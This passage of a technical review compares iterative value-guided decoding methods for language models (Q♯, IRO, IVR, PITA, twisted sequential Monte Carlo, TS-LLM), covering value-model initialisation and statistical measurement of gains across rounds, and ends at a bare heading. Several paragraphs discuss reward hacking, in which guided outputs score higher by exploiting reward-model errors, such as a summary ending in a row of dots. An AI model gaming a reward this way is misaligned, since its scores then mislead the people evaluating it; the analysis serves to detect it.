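When β is small and answers are either right or wrong, the weight in Q♯ is almost proportional to p. Yang and Klein used this rule in FUDGE, and it amounts to sampling from the base model's correct answers. It only slightly favors the better of two good options. At β = 0.1, the setting in most of the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a token with a 90% chance of success gets 1.1 times the weight of one with an 80% chance. If the weights used average values instead, the factor would be 2.7.

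The results fit this pattern. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters solved 69.1% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K without guidance, 77.8% when guided by base-model averages and 78.4% when guided by Q♯. The KL divergence was 6.39 with the averages and 2.65 with Q♯. On a harder set of competition problems, the averages lowered accuracy slightly, from 25.4% to 24.9%, while Q♯ raised it to 27.1%. The divergence with Q♯ was again less than half that with the averages.

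Zhou and colleagues ran two rounds, and the base model wrote all the answers for the first. They took sixteen answers per question and dropped questions on which all sixteen were right or all were wrong. Training on every prefix after the switching point, not just the first, improved accuracy on validation problems by two to three points. The second round added about one point, a modest gain, as one would expect if later rounds only fill in missing prefixes.

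The fixed target is a disadvantage on hard problems because the base model has to finish each answer alone. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, most prefixes will have no successful completion in the data. The error bound that Zhou and colleagues prove for right-or-wrong rewards reflects this, since it grows with 1/p. In IRO and IVR, guided answers succeed more often as the rounds go on, so later training data contains more successes.

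### Why the end points differ

For each policy in the example, the table gives the average reward, the KL divergence over the whole answer, and the objective that Q♯ maximises, which is the reward minus 0.2 times the divergence.

| Policy | Starts with *a* | Picks *c* after *a* | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward − β · KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 20% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.250 |
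| Round one of IRO or IVR | 38% | 97% | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.439 |
| Replaced value model, from round two | 97% | 97% | 0.95 | 1.95 | 0.561 |
| Summed value models, round two | 95% | 99.98% | 0.96 | 2.00 | 0.561 |
| Summed value models, limit | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 2.30 | 0.539 |
| Fixed target | 87% | 97% | 0.89 | 1.58 | 0.572 |

Of the final policies, the fixed target's has the lowest reward and the best score on its own objective. The replaced value model overshoots because its values omit part of the KL penalty. Its value for *a* includes the 0.97 expected from *c*, but not the penalty for raising the probability of *c* from 20% to 97%. That shift has a KL divergence of 1.45, so the penalty is 0.29 at β = 0.2. Subtracting 0.29 from 0.97 gives 0.68, exactly the value that Q♯ assigns to *a*.

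A possible fix is to make the round-two labels the reward minus the penalties for all later tokens. The replaced value model would then reach the Q♯ optimum in that round. Liu and colleagues derive their tilted policy from an objective with a KL penalty, but they define the optimal value as the average reward when the optimal policy finishes the answer, without subtracting any penalty. That definition gives 0.97 for *a*.

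IRO goes further for a different reason. Each round penalises departure from the previous round's policy rather than from the base model, so movement in earlier rounds adds nothing to the penalty. With a constant β, only the number of rounds limits how far the policy can move from the base model.

Whether that is a fault depends on the reward. If the reward is exactly what the developer wants, an average of 1 is better than 0.89. If the reward model has errors, stopping after two or three rounds limits reward hacking, but the formula itself has nothing that limits it. Q♯ can also reach an average reward close to 1 in the example with a smaller β, which requires no further training because β enters only at decoding time.

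The differences are much larger when good answers are rare. Suppose the base model picks *c* after *a* only one time in a thousand and everything else stays the same.

| | Base model | Round one | Round two | Round three | Round four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed value models | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Replaced value model | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fixed target | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

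Under replacement, the second round lowers the reward. Guidance at β = 0.2 raises the probability of *c* to only 13%, so *a* is worth 0.13. The first value model underestimated *a* at 0.001, which kept the policy away from it. With the corrected value, the policy chooses *a* more often, even though *b* is still better. A more accurate value model does not guarantee a higher average reward when the policy samples tokens and the penalty keeps it close to the base model.

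Adding value models works here because each round raises the probability of *c*, from 0.1% to 13% and then 96%, until *a* is the better start. The largest gain comes in round three. With real training data, though, this increase might never begin, because only one unguided answer in two thousand would be *ac*, and a value model trained without any such answers would have no basis for favouring *c*.

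### Relatives of the fixed target

*PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies the Q♯ loop to preferences, without a reward model. The guided policy writes an answer up to a random point. The base model then finishes it once by greedy search and several times by sampling, and a judge compares each sampled ending with the greedy one. From the comparisons in all rounds, the value model learns to predict how likely a sampled ending is to beat the greedy one.

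If preferences follow the logistic rule used in reward models, the log-odds that one ending beats another equal the difference in their rewards. V⋆ can then be computed from the win probabilities of individual endings, up to a constant that doesn't affect the choice of token. In practice, Bobbili and colleagues have the model predict one average win probability per prefix and convert that average into log-odds.

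The shortcut loses the variation that Q♯ relies on. If *b* is the greedy answer in the original example, an answer that starts with *a* wins with an average probability of 0.47, which translates into a value of 0.20 for *a*, against 0.3 for *b*. The value of 0.20 is nearly the same as the base-model average, so the average reward would stay at about 0.55 however many rounds followed. On GSM8K, PITA solved 77.1% of problems, close to Q♯'s 78.4%, but with a KL divergence of 6.15. Bobbili and colleagues attribute the extra divergence to the source of their preference labels. The shortcut may also contribute, since guidance with base-model averages led to a similar divergence in tests by Zhou and colleagues.

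Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, a method from statistics, has the same fixed target. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for sampling complete answers with probability proportional to π_base · exp(r/β). A "twist" function estimates, for each prefix, the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions. The ideal twist is therefore exp(V⋆/β), which is 30.5 for *a* and 4.5 for *b*.

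The sampler writes many answers in parallel and, after each token, redraws the whole set at random in proportion to how much the twist has changed. Promising prefixes are copied and poor ones disappear. In the example, with 100 partial answers, about 50 start with *a* before the first redraw and about 87 after it. At the second token, the weight of answers ending in *c* rises by a factor of 4.9, and those ending in *d* lose almost all of theirs. This leaves about 85 copies of *ac*, 2 of *ad* and 13 answers that start with *b*, which are the Q♯ proportions.

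Redrawing preserves the proportions among candidates, whereas beam search keeps only the top ones. The last step uses the true reward instead of the twist, so a poor twist makes the sampler less efficient but doesn't change what it converges to as the number of parallel answers grows.

Zhao and colleagues train the twist by raising its value on prefixes of answers drawn from the target and lowering it on prefixes where it is currently too high. When they can't sample from the target directly, they use the current twist to propose answers, then reweight those answers by their true rewards. Generation and training alternate throughout, so there's no clear boundary between rounds.

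In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) bring back distinct rounds for diffusion models, which produce images or text by refining noise in many small steps. They use rounds because the weights are noisy. In the two-token example, samples from the base model would have weights of 148 for *ac*, 4.5 for *b* answers and 1 for *ad*. With sixteen samples, one or two would determine the whole update.

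Each round therefore raises the weights to a power between 0 and 1, chosen to keep the new distribution within a set KL divergence of the current one. At a power of one half, the weights above become 12.2, 2.1 and 1. The next twist is trained to match the samples in those proportions, and the following round moves part of the remaining way to the target. Like IRO, the method limits how far each round moves from the previous policy, but its target is fixed, and exact updates would stop there.

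In a test on text, Wang and colleagues compared three rounds of sixteen samples each with a sampler that had no learned twist and drew 48 samples at once. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under another language model, was part of the reward. It fell from 36.7 to 29.8, and the text had fewer distinct words and phrases.

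## What each round's value model is initialised from

From the second round on, the value model can be initialised in two ways. A fresh start uses the weights that the first round began with, while a warm start uses the weights of the previous round's value model. IRO uses warm starts. *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing the choice. Its fresh start did better, but was also trained on more data.

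### Starting points in published methods

Zhang and colleagues initialise IRO's first value model from the reward model and each later one from the previous value model. Every round uses the same training settings, including a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and ten passes over the data, and trains only on answers from that round.

A reward model is a natural starting point because it already scores complete answers, and the value of a complete answer is its reward. Training then has to teach it to score unfinished answers. But the value model must have the same size and architecture as the reward model. In the instruction-following experiment by Liu and colleagues, the reward model had 8 billion parameters and the value model 1 billion, so they could not copy the weights. They started IVR's first value model from a pretrained language model instead. They did the same for summaries and dialogue,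 even though the reward model there had the same 1-billion-parameter architecture as the value model.

Liu and colleagues don't say what IVR's second value model starts from. Their pseudocode initialises the value model once, before the loop over rounds, which would mean a warm start if taken literally. This is weak evidence, because they probably didn't intend every line of the pseudocode to be taken that way. Each round trains on newly generated answers, and they don't mention keeping old ones.

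Zhou and colleagues initialise Q♯'s value model from a language model with 1 billion parameters, or 3 billion in some tests with a larger base model. They describe later rounds as updating the current weights, which suggests a warm start. In their pseudocode, each round's weights are those that minimise the loss on the data from all rounds, and this objective doesn't depend on the starting weights. PITA also pools its data across rounds.

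The convergence proofs don't show which initialisation is better, because they assume that training finds a good fit from any starting point. They differ in how they use data from earlier rounds. In the IRO theorem, the error from inaccurate values shrinks with the square root of the number of answers in a single round, and answers from earlier rounds don't reduce it. In the Q♯ theorem, data accumulates, and the average error over all rounds keeps falling as the number of rounds grows.

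### What a warm start saves

Much of what a value model learns in one round still holds in the next, especially near the end of an answer. In the two-token example, only the value of *a* changes between the first two rounds, so a warm-started model must relearn one value, whereas a fresh model must learn all four.

The benefit depends on how noisy the new labels are. Suppose the old value model was exact for its own policy, the true value of a prefix has since shifted by d, and the new data contains n independent labels for that prefix with standard deviation σ. If training moves the prediction a fraction w of the way from the old value to the average of the new labels, the expected squared error is

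(1 − w)² · d² + w² · σ²/n

The model keeps the old value at w = 0 and uses only the new labels at w = 1. The table shows the error for σ = 1.

| Shift in value | New labels | Old value kept | New labels alone | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 0.235 |

With four labels and a small shift, moving halfway from the old value to the estimate from the new labels cuts the error in half, but with a hundred labels or a large shift, the old value barely helps. A warm start can also increase the error if training stops too early. For example, moving only halfway after a shift of 2 gives an error of 1.06, about four times the error from using the new labels alone.

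Gradient descent from the old weights behaves roughly like this mixture, and more steps bring w closer to 1. IRO makes ten passes over the data, which probably erases most of the old value for prefixes that appear often in the new answers, so the starting weights matter mainly for prefixes that are rare in those answers.

Many of those prefixes are bad, because guidance steers away from bad prefixes. In the two-token example, *ad* makes up 40% of the base model's answers but only 1% of the first-round guided policy's, so a thousand second-round answers would contain about ten examples of it instead of four hundred. The base model still proposes *d* after *a* 80% of the time, so the value model has to score *d* low there. A model started fresh and trained only on the new answers would have to learn this from about ten examples, whereas a warm-started model has already learned it.

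This matters more for IVR than for IRO, because in IRO the first value model still lowers *d*'s score even if the newest model's estimate is uncertain.

### What a warm start can carry over

A warm-started model can lose this knowledge during training, which machine learning researchers call forgetting. The new data contains only ten examples of *ad*, so changes that improve the fit elsewhere can shift the model's value for *ad*, and the resulting error adds little to the loss.

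Keeping the old answers in the training data would prevent it, but in IRO and IVR the old answers' labels for early prefixes are out of date. Labels for complete answers remain correct, so a developer could keep the old answers but train only on their last few tokens. That would preserve the low value of *ad* without pulling the value of *a* back toward 0.2.

A warm start can also pass on mistakes. Suppose the first value model overrates answers that open with an apology, and the second round's data contains too few such answers to correct the error. The second value model will probably overrate them too. In IVR the error persists, but IRO sums the two models' values, so the error is included twice.

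Adding value models can reduce error if their mistakes are unrelated, because some of them cancel. If t value models have errors of equal variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² · (1 + (t − 1)ρ) / t

If three models have unrelated errors, each with variance σ², the variance of their average error is a third of σ². With a correlation of 0.8 it is 87% of σ², so the two extra models remove very little error. Beam search in effect averages the value models, so a mistake they share doesn't grow as models are added. Sampling from the tilted policy uses their sum, so a shared mistake does grow. At β = 1, an overestimate of half a point multiplies a token's weight by 1.6 if one model makes it and by 4.5 if three do.

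Unequal βs give the rounds unequal weights. For general instructions, Zhang and colleagues used βs of 1, 2 and 2.5, which gives the first value model 53% of the total weight after three rounds. A mistake that only the first model makes would then count at about half strength, rising to full strength if both later models inherited it in full.

IRO's warm starts don't seem to carry every early mistake into later models. Zhang and colleagues found that the first value model did relatively poorly when the search considered many candidates, and that later rounds corrected this. They suspected the first model had too little training data. But a warm-started second model has had twenty passes of training in total, over two sets of answers, so some of the correction could come from the extra training rather than the guided policy's answers.

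A further risk is loss of plasticity, in which a neural network trained on a series of changing targets becomes slower to learn new ones. Some of its units may stop responding to any input, or its weights may grow so large that ordinary updates hardly change its output. A severe loss seems unlikely over two or three rounds, because the targets change only a few times. Overfitting is a more immediate concern, because ten passes over answers that each carry a single copied score could teach the value model accidental features of those answers, and the next round would start from that model.

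### The closest comparison

Feng and colleagues tested both kinds of initialisation in TS-LLM, a system that combines a language model with tree search. On GSM8K, the language model generates up to six possible next sentences at each step. The search uses value estimates to explore the tree, then picks the most-visited sentence. A second predictor, the outcome reward model, estimates whether a finished answer is correct.

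For the first round, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 on the 7,500 training problems and sampled up to 51 answers to each without search. They labelled correct answers 1 and wrong answers −1, then trained the value model and the outcome reward model on them. Guided search then produced up to 12 more answers per problem, for a total of 78,700 distinct answers.

They trained two value models with these new answers. One started from the original weights and learned from a mix of old and new answers. The other started from the first round's value model and learned only from the new answers. Each cell below gives accuracy on the test problems, first with the old language model and then with a new one that they had fine-tuned partly on correct answers from the search.

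| | New answers only | Old and new answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | not tested | 53.2%, 56.5% |
| Previous value model's weights | 52.0%, 55.2% | not tested |

Keeping the first round's value model gave 51.9% with the old language model and 54.1% with the new one. With the old language model, the case closest to guided decoding, new training added almost nothing from a warm start but 1.3 points from a fresh start. Feng and colleagues point out that this differs from experience in reinforcement learning, where the critic normally continues from its previous weights.

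The comparison doesn't show that the starting weights made the difference, because the freshly started model also had more training. It learned from 359,000 answers, and the warm-started model learned from 78,700. With three passes over the data and 128 answers per update, the fresh model received about 8,400 updates and the warm-started model about 1,800. Adding the warm-started model's first-round training, which was up to 3,000 updates, brings its total to at most about 4,800.

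In a separate test of first-round training, Feng and colleagues increased the number of answers per problem from 17 to 50, and accuracy rose from 49.7% to 52.7%, more than twice the gap between the two kinds of start. The warm-started model had already been trained on the old answers once, so it would be at a similar disadvantage only if it forgot much of what it had learned from them. This is plausible because the learning rate, which had fallen to zero by the end of the first round, rose again to 2 × 10⁻⁵, nearly seven times the rate in IRO. A warm start with a lower learning rate might have preserved more of what the model had learned.

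The differences are also small, since a gap of 1.2 or 1.3 points is about 16 of the 1,300 test problems. The reported variation comes from repeating the search three times with the same value models, so it doesn't include the variation that retraining them would add. In both versions, Feng and colleagues retrained the outcome reward model along with the value model, so part of either gain could come from better scoring of finished answers.

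Another of their experiments is more informative about old data, although it has no warm start. A small GPT-2 model answered general prompts, and a reward model scored the answers. Both value models started from the original weights, made two passes over the data and trained on 50 answers per prompt. For the second model, 10 of the 50 answers came from guided search and the other 40 were old. The average reward with the original language model rose from 2.22 to 2.48.

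Since the starting weights and the amount of data were the same, the gain must come from the new answers, the retrained outcome reward model or chance. The gain suggests that a round can still improve results when old answers are mixed in, even though their labels describe a different policy. It doesn't show that the mixture is better than 50 new answers would have been.

### Separating weights from data

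Training two more value models would fill the table's empty cells and separate the effects. One would start from the original weights and learn only from the new answers. The other would continue from the previous value model and learn from both old and new answers. Comparing the rows would show the effect of the starting weights for each dataset, and comparing the columns would show the effect of keeping old answers.

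The mixed dataset is larger as well as more varied, so the experiment should include a version cut to 78,700 answers. A fixed number of updates could favour the warm start, which needs fewer, so each run should continue until its error on unseen prefixes stops falling. The outcome reward model should stay the same throughout, and each combination needs several training runs. Having the guided policy complete a set of prefixes many times, as Han and colleagues did with the base model, could measure accuracy directly. A held-out judge could then score the answers each value model helps to produce.

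If both models train on the old and new answers together, the warm start and the fresh start should perform about equally, because both models have the same information. If they train only on the new answers, the warm start should perform better when there are few of them, and its lead should shrink as their number grows. If the fresh start performed better in this second case, despite having less information, the likely explanation would be that the warm-started model had inherited errors, overfitted or lost plasticity.

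For IRO, the experiment would also have to test the value models in combination. Suppose a warm-started second model has the same error variance as the first, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The average of the two models would have 90% of the error variance of either model alone. If the second model were instead trained from a fresh start and had 50% more error variance than the first, but uncorrelated errors, the average would have about 63% of the first model's error variance. A fresh start could therefore improve IRO's guidance even if it produced a worse value model.

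## How gains across rounds are measured

IRO and IVR both gain less from later rounds than from the first, but how much less depends on the measure and the starting point. For one model that IRO guided, the first of three rounds produced 83% of the total improvement over the unguided base model, but 41% of the improvement over best-of-16.

### Average reward

The simplest measure is the average score that a reward model gives to guided answers on test prompts. Liu and colleagues used it to compare rounds of IVR, with chunkwise beam search and 300 test prompts per task. The table also includes VAS, one of the strongest single-round methods they tested.

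| Task | VAS | IVR, one round | IVR, two rounds | IVR, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 4.15 | 4.25 | 4.3 | not tested |
| Dialogue | about 2.7 | 2.82 | about 3.1 | 3.15 |

On summaries, the unguided base model scored 3.2. The first round of training added 1.05 and the second added 0.05. In dialogue, the second round added about 0.28 and the third about 0.05.

Rewards have no natural unit, but the loss used to train reward models ties differences in reward to preference probabilities. If one answer scores d points more than another, people should prefer it with probability σ(d). A lead of 1.05 corresponds to winning 74% of comparisons, a lead of 0.28 to 57% and a lead of 0.05 to 51%.

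A gain of 0.05 could also be chance. Liu and colleagues ran every experiment with five random seeds, but they don't report how much the rewards vary. Suppose that repeated answers to the same prompt have rewards with a standard deviation of 1, and that the true benefit of an extra round varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. With five answers to each of 300 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two rounds (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

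√(0.5²/300 + 2 · 1²/1500) = 0.047

On these assumptions, the gain of 0.28 is six standard errors and the gain of 0.05 is about one. The calculation leaves out variation from retraining the value model, which could be larger.

Average reward can also rise without the answers getting better. The same reward model labelled IVR's training answers and produced the scores in the table, so a later round could score higher by exploiting that model's errors. Reward models can give high scores even to text with obvious faults. Zhang and colleagues print a second-round IRO summary of a post about overeating that ends in a row of about thirty dots. It scored 3.20, while the summary written by a person scored 3.08.

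The IVR results also lack a best-of-N score, so it's unclear whether any round of IVR did better than sampling several answers and keeping the best. If the rewards of the base model's answers to one prompt were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6, the best of sixteen would score 1.06 above the average, as much as IVR's first round added on summaries.

### Reward at equal KL divergence

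A later round may raise the reward only because it moves the guided policy further from the base model, which a smaller β might have done without new training. To check, researchers run each value model at many settings of β, plot the average reward against the KL divergence, and compare the curves at the same divergence.

Comparing rounds at the same divergence can make the measured gain much smaller. In the two-token example, replacing the first value model with the second at β = 0.2 raises the average reward from 0.55 to 0.95, but also raises the divergence from 0.58 to 1.95. Raising β to 0.49 weakens the second model's guidance and brings the divergence back to 0.58, but the reward is then only 0.03 higher than in round one.

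Comparing the two models at that one point would understate the benefit of the second round. The first model's divergence never exceeds 0.69, however small β gets, because its policy ends up always writing *b*, which earns a reward of 0.3. Only the second model can earn more reward by diverging further, so the whole curve is more informative than any single point on it.

Liu and colleagues plotted such curves for IVR after two rounds. On summaries, at a divergence of 0.8, IVR's reward was about 3.5 and every other method's was below 3.2. In dialogue, at a divergence of 0.3, IVR reached 1.75, compared with 1.5 for VAS and 1.65 for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They did not plot a curve for IVR after one round, so the figures don't show how much of the second round's gain would remain at equal divergence.

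The curves also come from sampling, while the round-by-round rewards come from beam search. The divergence is hard to calculate for beam search because the probability of returning a given answer depends on all the other candidates the search might have drawn. Liu and colleagues compared beam-search results by reward alone.

One policy may exploit the reward model more than another at the same KL divergence, because KL divergence treats harmless and harmful changes of wording alike.

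### Win rates and answer length

A win rate against a fixed opponent is easier to interpret than a reward, but it ignores how much better the preferred answer is.

Win rates can also make the gains from later rounds look smaller when quality is improving steadily. If a guided policy starts with a 50% win rate and each round raises its log-odds of winning by 0.5, its win rate rises to 62%, 73% and then 82%, so the gains fall from 12 points to 11 and then 9. The effect is strongest against a weak opponent, when the win rate has little room left to rise. It's negligible for win rates between 40% and 50%, where most of IRO's results against GPT-4 lie.

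The judge is often another language model, and such judges tend to favour longer answers. This matters for comparisons between rounds because repeated training on preferences often makes answers longer. AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions, therefore reports a length-controlled win rate next to the raw one. It fits a statistical model to the judge's verdicts, of the form

probability of a win = σ(quality + length effect + prompt effect)

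The length effect depends on how much longer one answer is than the other. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with this effect set to zero. Ignoring the prompt effect, a model with a quality term of −0.4 whose longer answers add 0.3 has a raw win rate of 48% and a length-controlled win rate of 40%.

The adjustment corrects only for length, so a later round whose answers use more headings or a more confident tone could still score higher because of the judge's bias toward them. The adjustment can also remove some real improvement if answers became longer because they included something useful.

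### IRO on AlpacaEval 2

Zhang and colleagues tested IRO on all 805 prompts. They used value models with 7 billion parameters to guide the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. GPT-4 judged each answer against one that GPT-4 had written. The table gives the percentage win rates.

| Base model and measure | Unguided | Best-of-16 | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
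| 8B, length-controlled | 30.71 | 39.61 | 41.06 | 42.20 | 43.11 |
| 8B, raw | 29.63 | 38.14 | 37.32 | 40.00 | 41.00 |
| 70B, length-controlled | 43.11 | 47.45 | 49.00 | 49.75 | 49.77 |
| 70B, raw | 43.11 | 47.58 | 48.32 | 49.19 | 49.07 |

The abstract of the same paper gives the 8B model's final length-controlled score as 43.80, not 43.11. The higher figure also appears in an earlier workshop paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Inference Time* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), so the abstract probably kept a number from the older experiments. The full paper, posted in June 2025, has no revised version on its public record. The table is the better source because it reports all three rounds together.

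The 8B model's length-controlled score rises by 10.35 points over the unguided model in the first round, then by 1.14 and 0.91 points in the next two. The corresponding gains for the 70B model are 5.89, 0.75 and 0.02 points. Most of the improvement seems to come from the first value model.

The first round adds both a search over sixteen candidates and a value model. Best-of-16 generates the same number of tokens and selects the final response by reward in the same way, but without a value model. It alone accounts for 8.90 points of the 8B model's 10.35-point first-round gain and 4.34 of the 70B model's 5.89. Measured from best-of-16, the gains in rounds one to three are 1.45, 1.14 and 0.91 points for the 8B model and 1.55, 0.75 and 0.02 for the 70B model. With this baseline, the 8B gains shrink gradually instead of dropping sharply after round one, while the 70B gains still fall to almost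 nothing by round three.

Best-of-16 is also an imperfect starting point because its sixteen answers are independent, whereas the finalists in IRO's search continue at most four partial answers and so share openings. With a useless value model, the search would probably do worse than best-of-16, so the first value model may contribute more than 1.45 points. Running the same search with random scores instead of values would give a better baseline.

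But searching in chunks may help even without value training. Zhang and colleagues also tested weak-to-strong search, which searches in chunks and scores text by how much more probable it is under a fine-tuned small model than under the same model before fine-tuning. It beat best-of-16 selection using the same kind of score by 0.95 points on the 8B model and 0.92 on the 70B model.

Choosing the best of many finished answers can also hide differences between the systems that wrote them. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) gives an extreme example. Training on an AI judge's verdicts had damaged a coding model, which then wrote code that could not be parsed. The evaluation counted a problem as solved if a judge approved at least one of the model's attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, the difference between the damaged model and the original almost disappeared. IRO's final selection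 could also make a weak value model look nearly as good as a strong one, since a single good finalist is enough. Reporting the average quality of all sixteen finalists would help reveal such a difference.

The raw win rates follow a different pattern from the length-controlled ones, with the largest gain in round two for both models. The 8B model's raw win rate is 0.82 points below best-of-16 after round one, then rises by 2.68 points in round two and 1.00 in round three. For the 70B model, the corresponding changes are +0.74, +0.87 and −0.12 points.

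Length probably explains part of this. The 8B model's raw win rate was 3.74 points below its length-controlled win rate after round one and 2.20 points below it after round two, which would be expected if its answers had grown longer. The length adjustment removes 1.54 of the 2.68 points that the second round added to the raw win rate.

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare IRO's answers directly with those from best-of-16. Here 50% means that the two methods are equally good.

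| Base model and measure | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, length-controlled | 55.42 | 55.75 | 57.00 |
| 8B, raw | 53.60 | 55.65 | 56.46 |
| 70B, length-controlled | 53.39 | 55.69 | 55.62 |
| 70B, raw | 52.86 | 53.91 | 55.45 |

The first round's gain, measured from 50%, is the largest in all four rows, but the later gains don't shrink steadily. With length control, the 8B model gains 0.33 points in round two and 1.25 in round three, while the 70B model gains 2.30 points in round two and loses 0.07 in round three.

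The 8B model's first round also beats best-of-16 in direct comparison by either measure, although its raw win rate against GPT-4 is lower than best-of-16's. A slightly better answer may beat the best-of-16 answer and still lose to GPT-4's, so the improvement wouldn't show in the win rate against GPT-4. Chance can also produce a difference this small.

### Sampling error

A win rate p measured on n prompts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a win rate of 43% on 805 prompts, this is 1.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.4 points on either side. The true standard error is probably a little smaller, because AlpacaEval 2 records the judge's confidence as a fraction instead of a win or loss. The formula gives only a rough estimate for length-controlled win rates.

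If the two rounds had used different sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference between their win rates would be about 2.5 points. Every length-controlled gain against GPT-4 after best-of-16 is smaller than that.

But all the rounds answered the same 805 prompts, so their results can be paired by prompt. Only prompts whose result changes between two rounds help show which round is better. If b prompts change from a loss to a win and c change from a win to a loss, the difference in win rate is (b − c)/n, where n is the total number of prompts, and its standard error is about √(b + c)/n. The standard error is 1.1 points if results change on 10% of prompts, less than half the unpaired figure, and 1.6 points if they change on 20%.

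Even with pairing, the gains between successive rounds are hard to tell from chance. The 8B model's second-round gain of 1.14 points would reach two standard errors only if results changed on at most about 21 of the 805 prompts, for example with 15 new wins and 6 new losses. Generating new answers with the same round's value model would probably change far more results than that, because the base model samples its text at random. If 20% of results changed, a gain of this size would need about 6,200 prompts to reach two standard errors. Zhang and colleagues report only overall win rates, which aren't enough to calculate the paired error.

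The evidence that IRO beats best-of-16 is stronger. By round three, its length-controlled win rate in direct comparison is 4.0 standard errors above 50% for the 8B model and 3.2 for the 70B model. Direct comparison is more sensitive because the judge compares the two methods' answers with each other instead of comparing each with a third answer. The same design could test whether one round improves on another, for example by comparing round two's answers with round one's on the same 805 prompts. A win rate above about 53.5% would be unlikely by chance.

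A judge can also change its verdict on the same text. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that one language model graded the same set of replies to 100 items four times and found 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable. The verdict varied on 18 items across the last three passes, so any two of those passes differed on 12 items on average. If GPT-4 were equally inconsistent on AlpacaEval 2, results would change on 12% of prompts even if two rounds wrote identical answers. The standard error from the judge alone would be 1.2 points, about as large as the 8B model's second-round gain. The figure for GPT-4 could be quite different, because it chooses the better of two answers, while the judge in *Agaram 2.5B* decided whether each reply was usable. Judging each pair several times and averaging would reduce this noise.

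The choice of β may have slightly favoured the second round. Zhang and colleagues compared eight values for that round on 200 prompts from AlpacaEval 2. β = 2 had the highest win rate, and they used the same value in the main experiment. If they chose it because of this comparison, some of the second round's gain could come from a value that happened to suit those prompts. With only 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance could easily have affected which value ranked first. Choosing β on separate prompts would avoid the problem.

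### Held-out judges

A held-out judge is a reward model, language model or person that took no part in training the value models. If its scores rise along with those of the training reward model, the improvement is less likely to come from exploiting that model's errors. GPT-4 isn't fully held out in IRO's AlpacaEval 2 experiment. The training scores came from a separate reward model, but that model was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had rated the answers. Some of the rise in win rate could therefore come from fitting GPT-4's preferences.

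Zhang and colleagues trained value models for summarization over three rounds, using a reward model with 1 billion parameters to score the training summaries. They tested on 300 posts with two judges that weren't used in training. A reward model with 6.9 billion parameters scored the test summaries, and the language model GPT-4o-mini compared each one with a summary written by a person. The value models had 1 billion parameters and guided base models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

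The held-out reward and the win rate rose in every round for both base models. The guided 1-billion-parameter model had a win rate 14 points higher than a version fine-tuned with DPO. The larger model overtook its DPO version only in the third round, and finished 2 points ahead. With 300 posts, the standard error of a single win rate near 50% is 2.9 points, so the larger model's lead could be chance. Still, the same upward trend appeared with two judges and two base models, which is better evidence that repeated rounds help than any single gain from one round to the next.

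GPT-4o-mini is the more independent of the two judges. Both reward models belong to the Pythia family and were trained on the same summary dataset, so they may share errors, including failing to penalize rows of dots. GPT-4o-mini was trained differently and is less likely to reward the same faults.

Zhang and colleagues print summaries of two of the posts with their reward scores. The scores show that later rounds can matter more than the first for an individual prompt.

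| Post and base model | Unguided | Best-of-16 | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overeating, 1B | −4.91 | −0.36 | −3.28 | −1.10 | 1.64 |
| Overeating, 6.9B | −4.88 | 2.30 | 2.83 | 3.20 | 4.44 |
| Dating, 1B | −5.53 | −3.56 | −3.65 | 0.98 | 2.83 |
| Dating, 6.9B | −3.52 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.39 | 2.20 |

Round one did worse than best-of-16 in three of the four rows, and round three added more than round two in three of the four. Zhang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate successive improvement, so they are weak evidence about the average post.

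There is less evidence from held-out judges for IVR. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the final IVR version's answers to the base model's 77.52% of the time, compared with 68.49% for VAS and 72.45% for DPO. *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the IVR paper, reported the same 77.52%. There is no matching figure for IVR after one round, so GPT-4's preferences can't be used to check the second round's gain of 0.28 in reward.

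The order of the answers can affect such win rates. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), a judge with 14 billion parameters preferred whichever text came first 58.1% of the time. Its verdict stayed the same on only 77.3% of pairs when the order was swapped, so the experimenters counted a win only if the same text won in both orders. The prompt that Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 presents the two answers one after the other and doesn't allow a tie. If the guided answer always came first, its position could explain part of the 77.52% win rate. A constant order would matter less for comparing rounds, because each round would get a similar advantage.

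Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare one round with two in their instruction-following experiment, where a separate reward model scored the training answers. On AlpacaEval 2, the two-round version had the highest length-controlled win rate of the methods they tested, at 26.0%. The standard error at that win rate is about 1.5 points. They did not test a third round on this task.

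## Why improvements shrink

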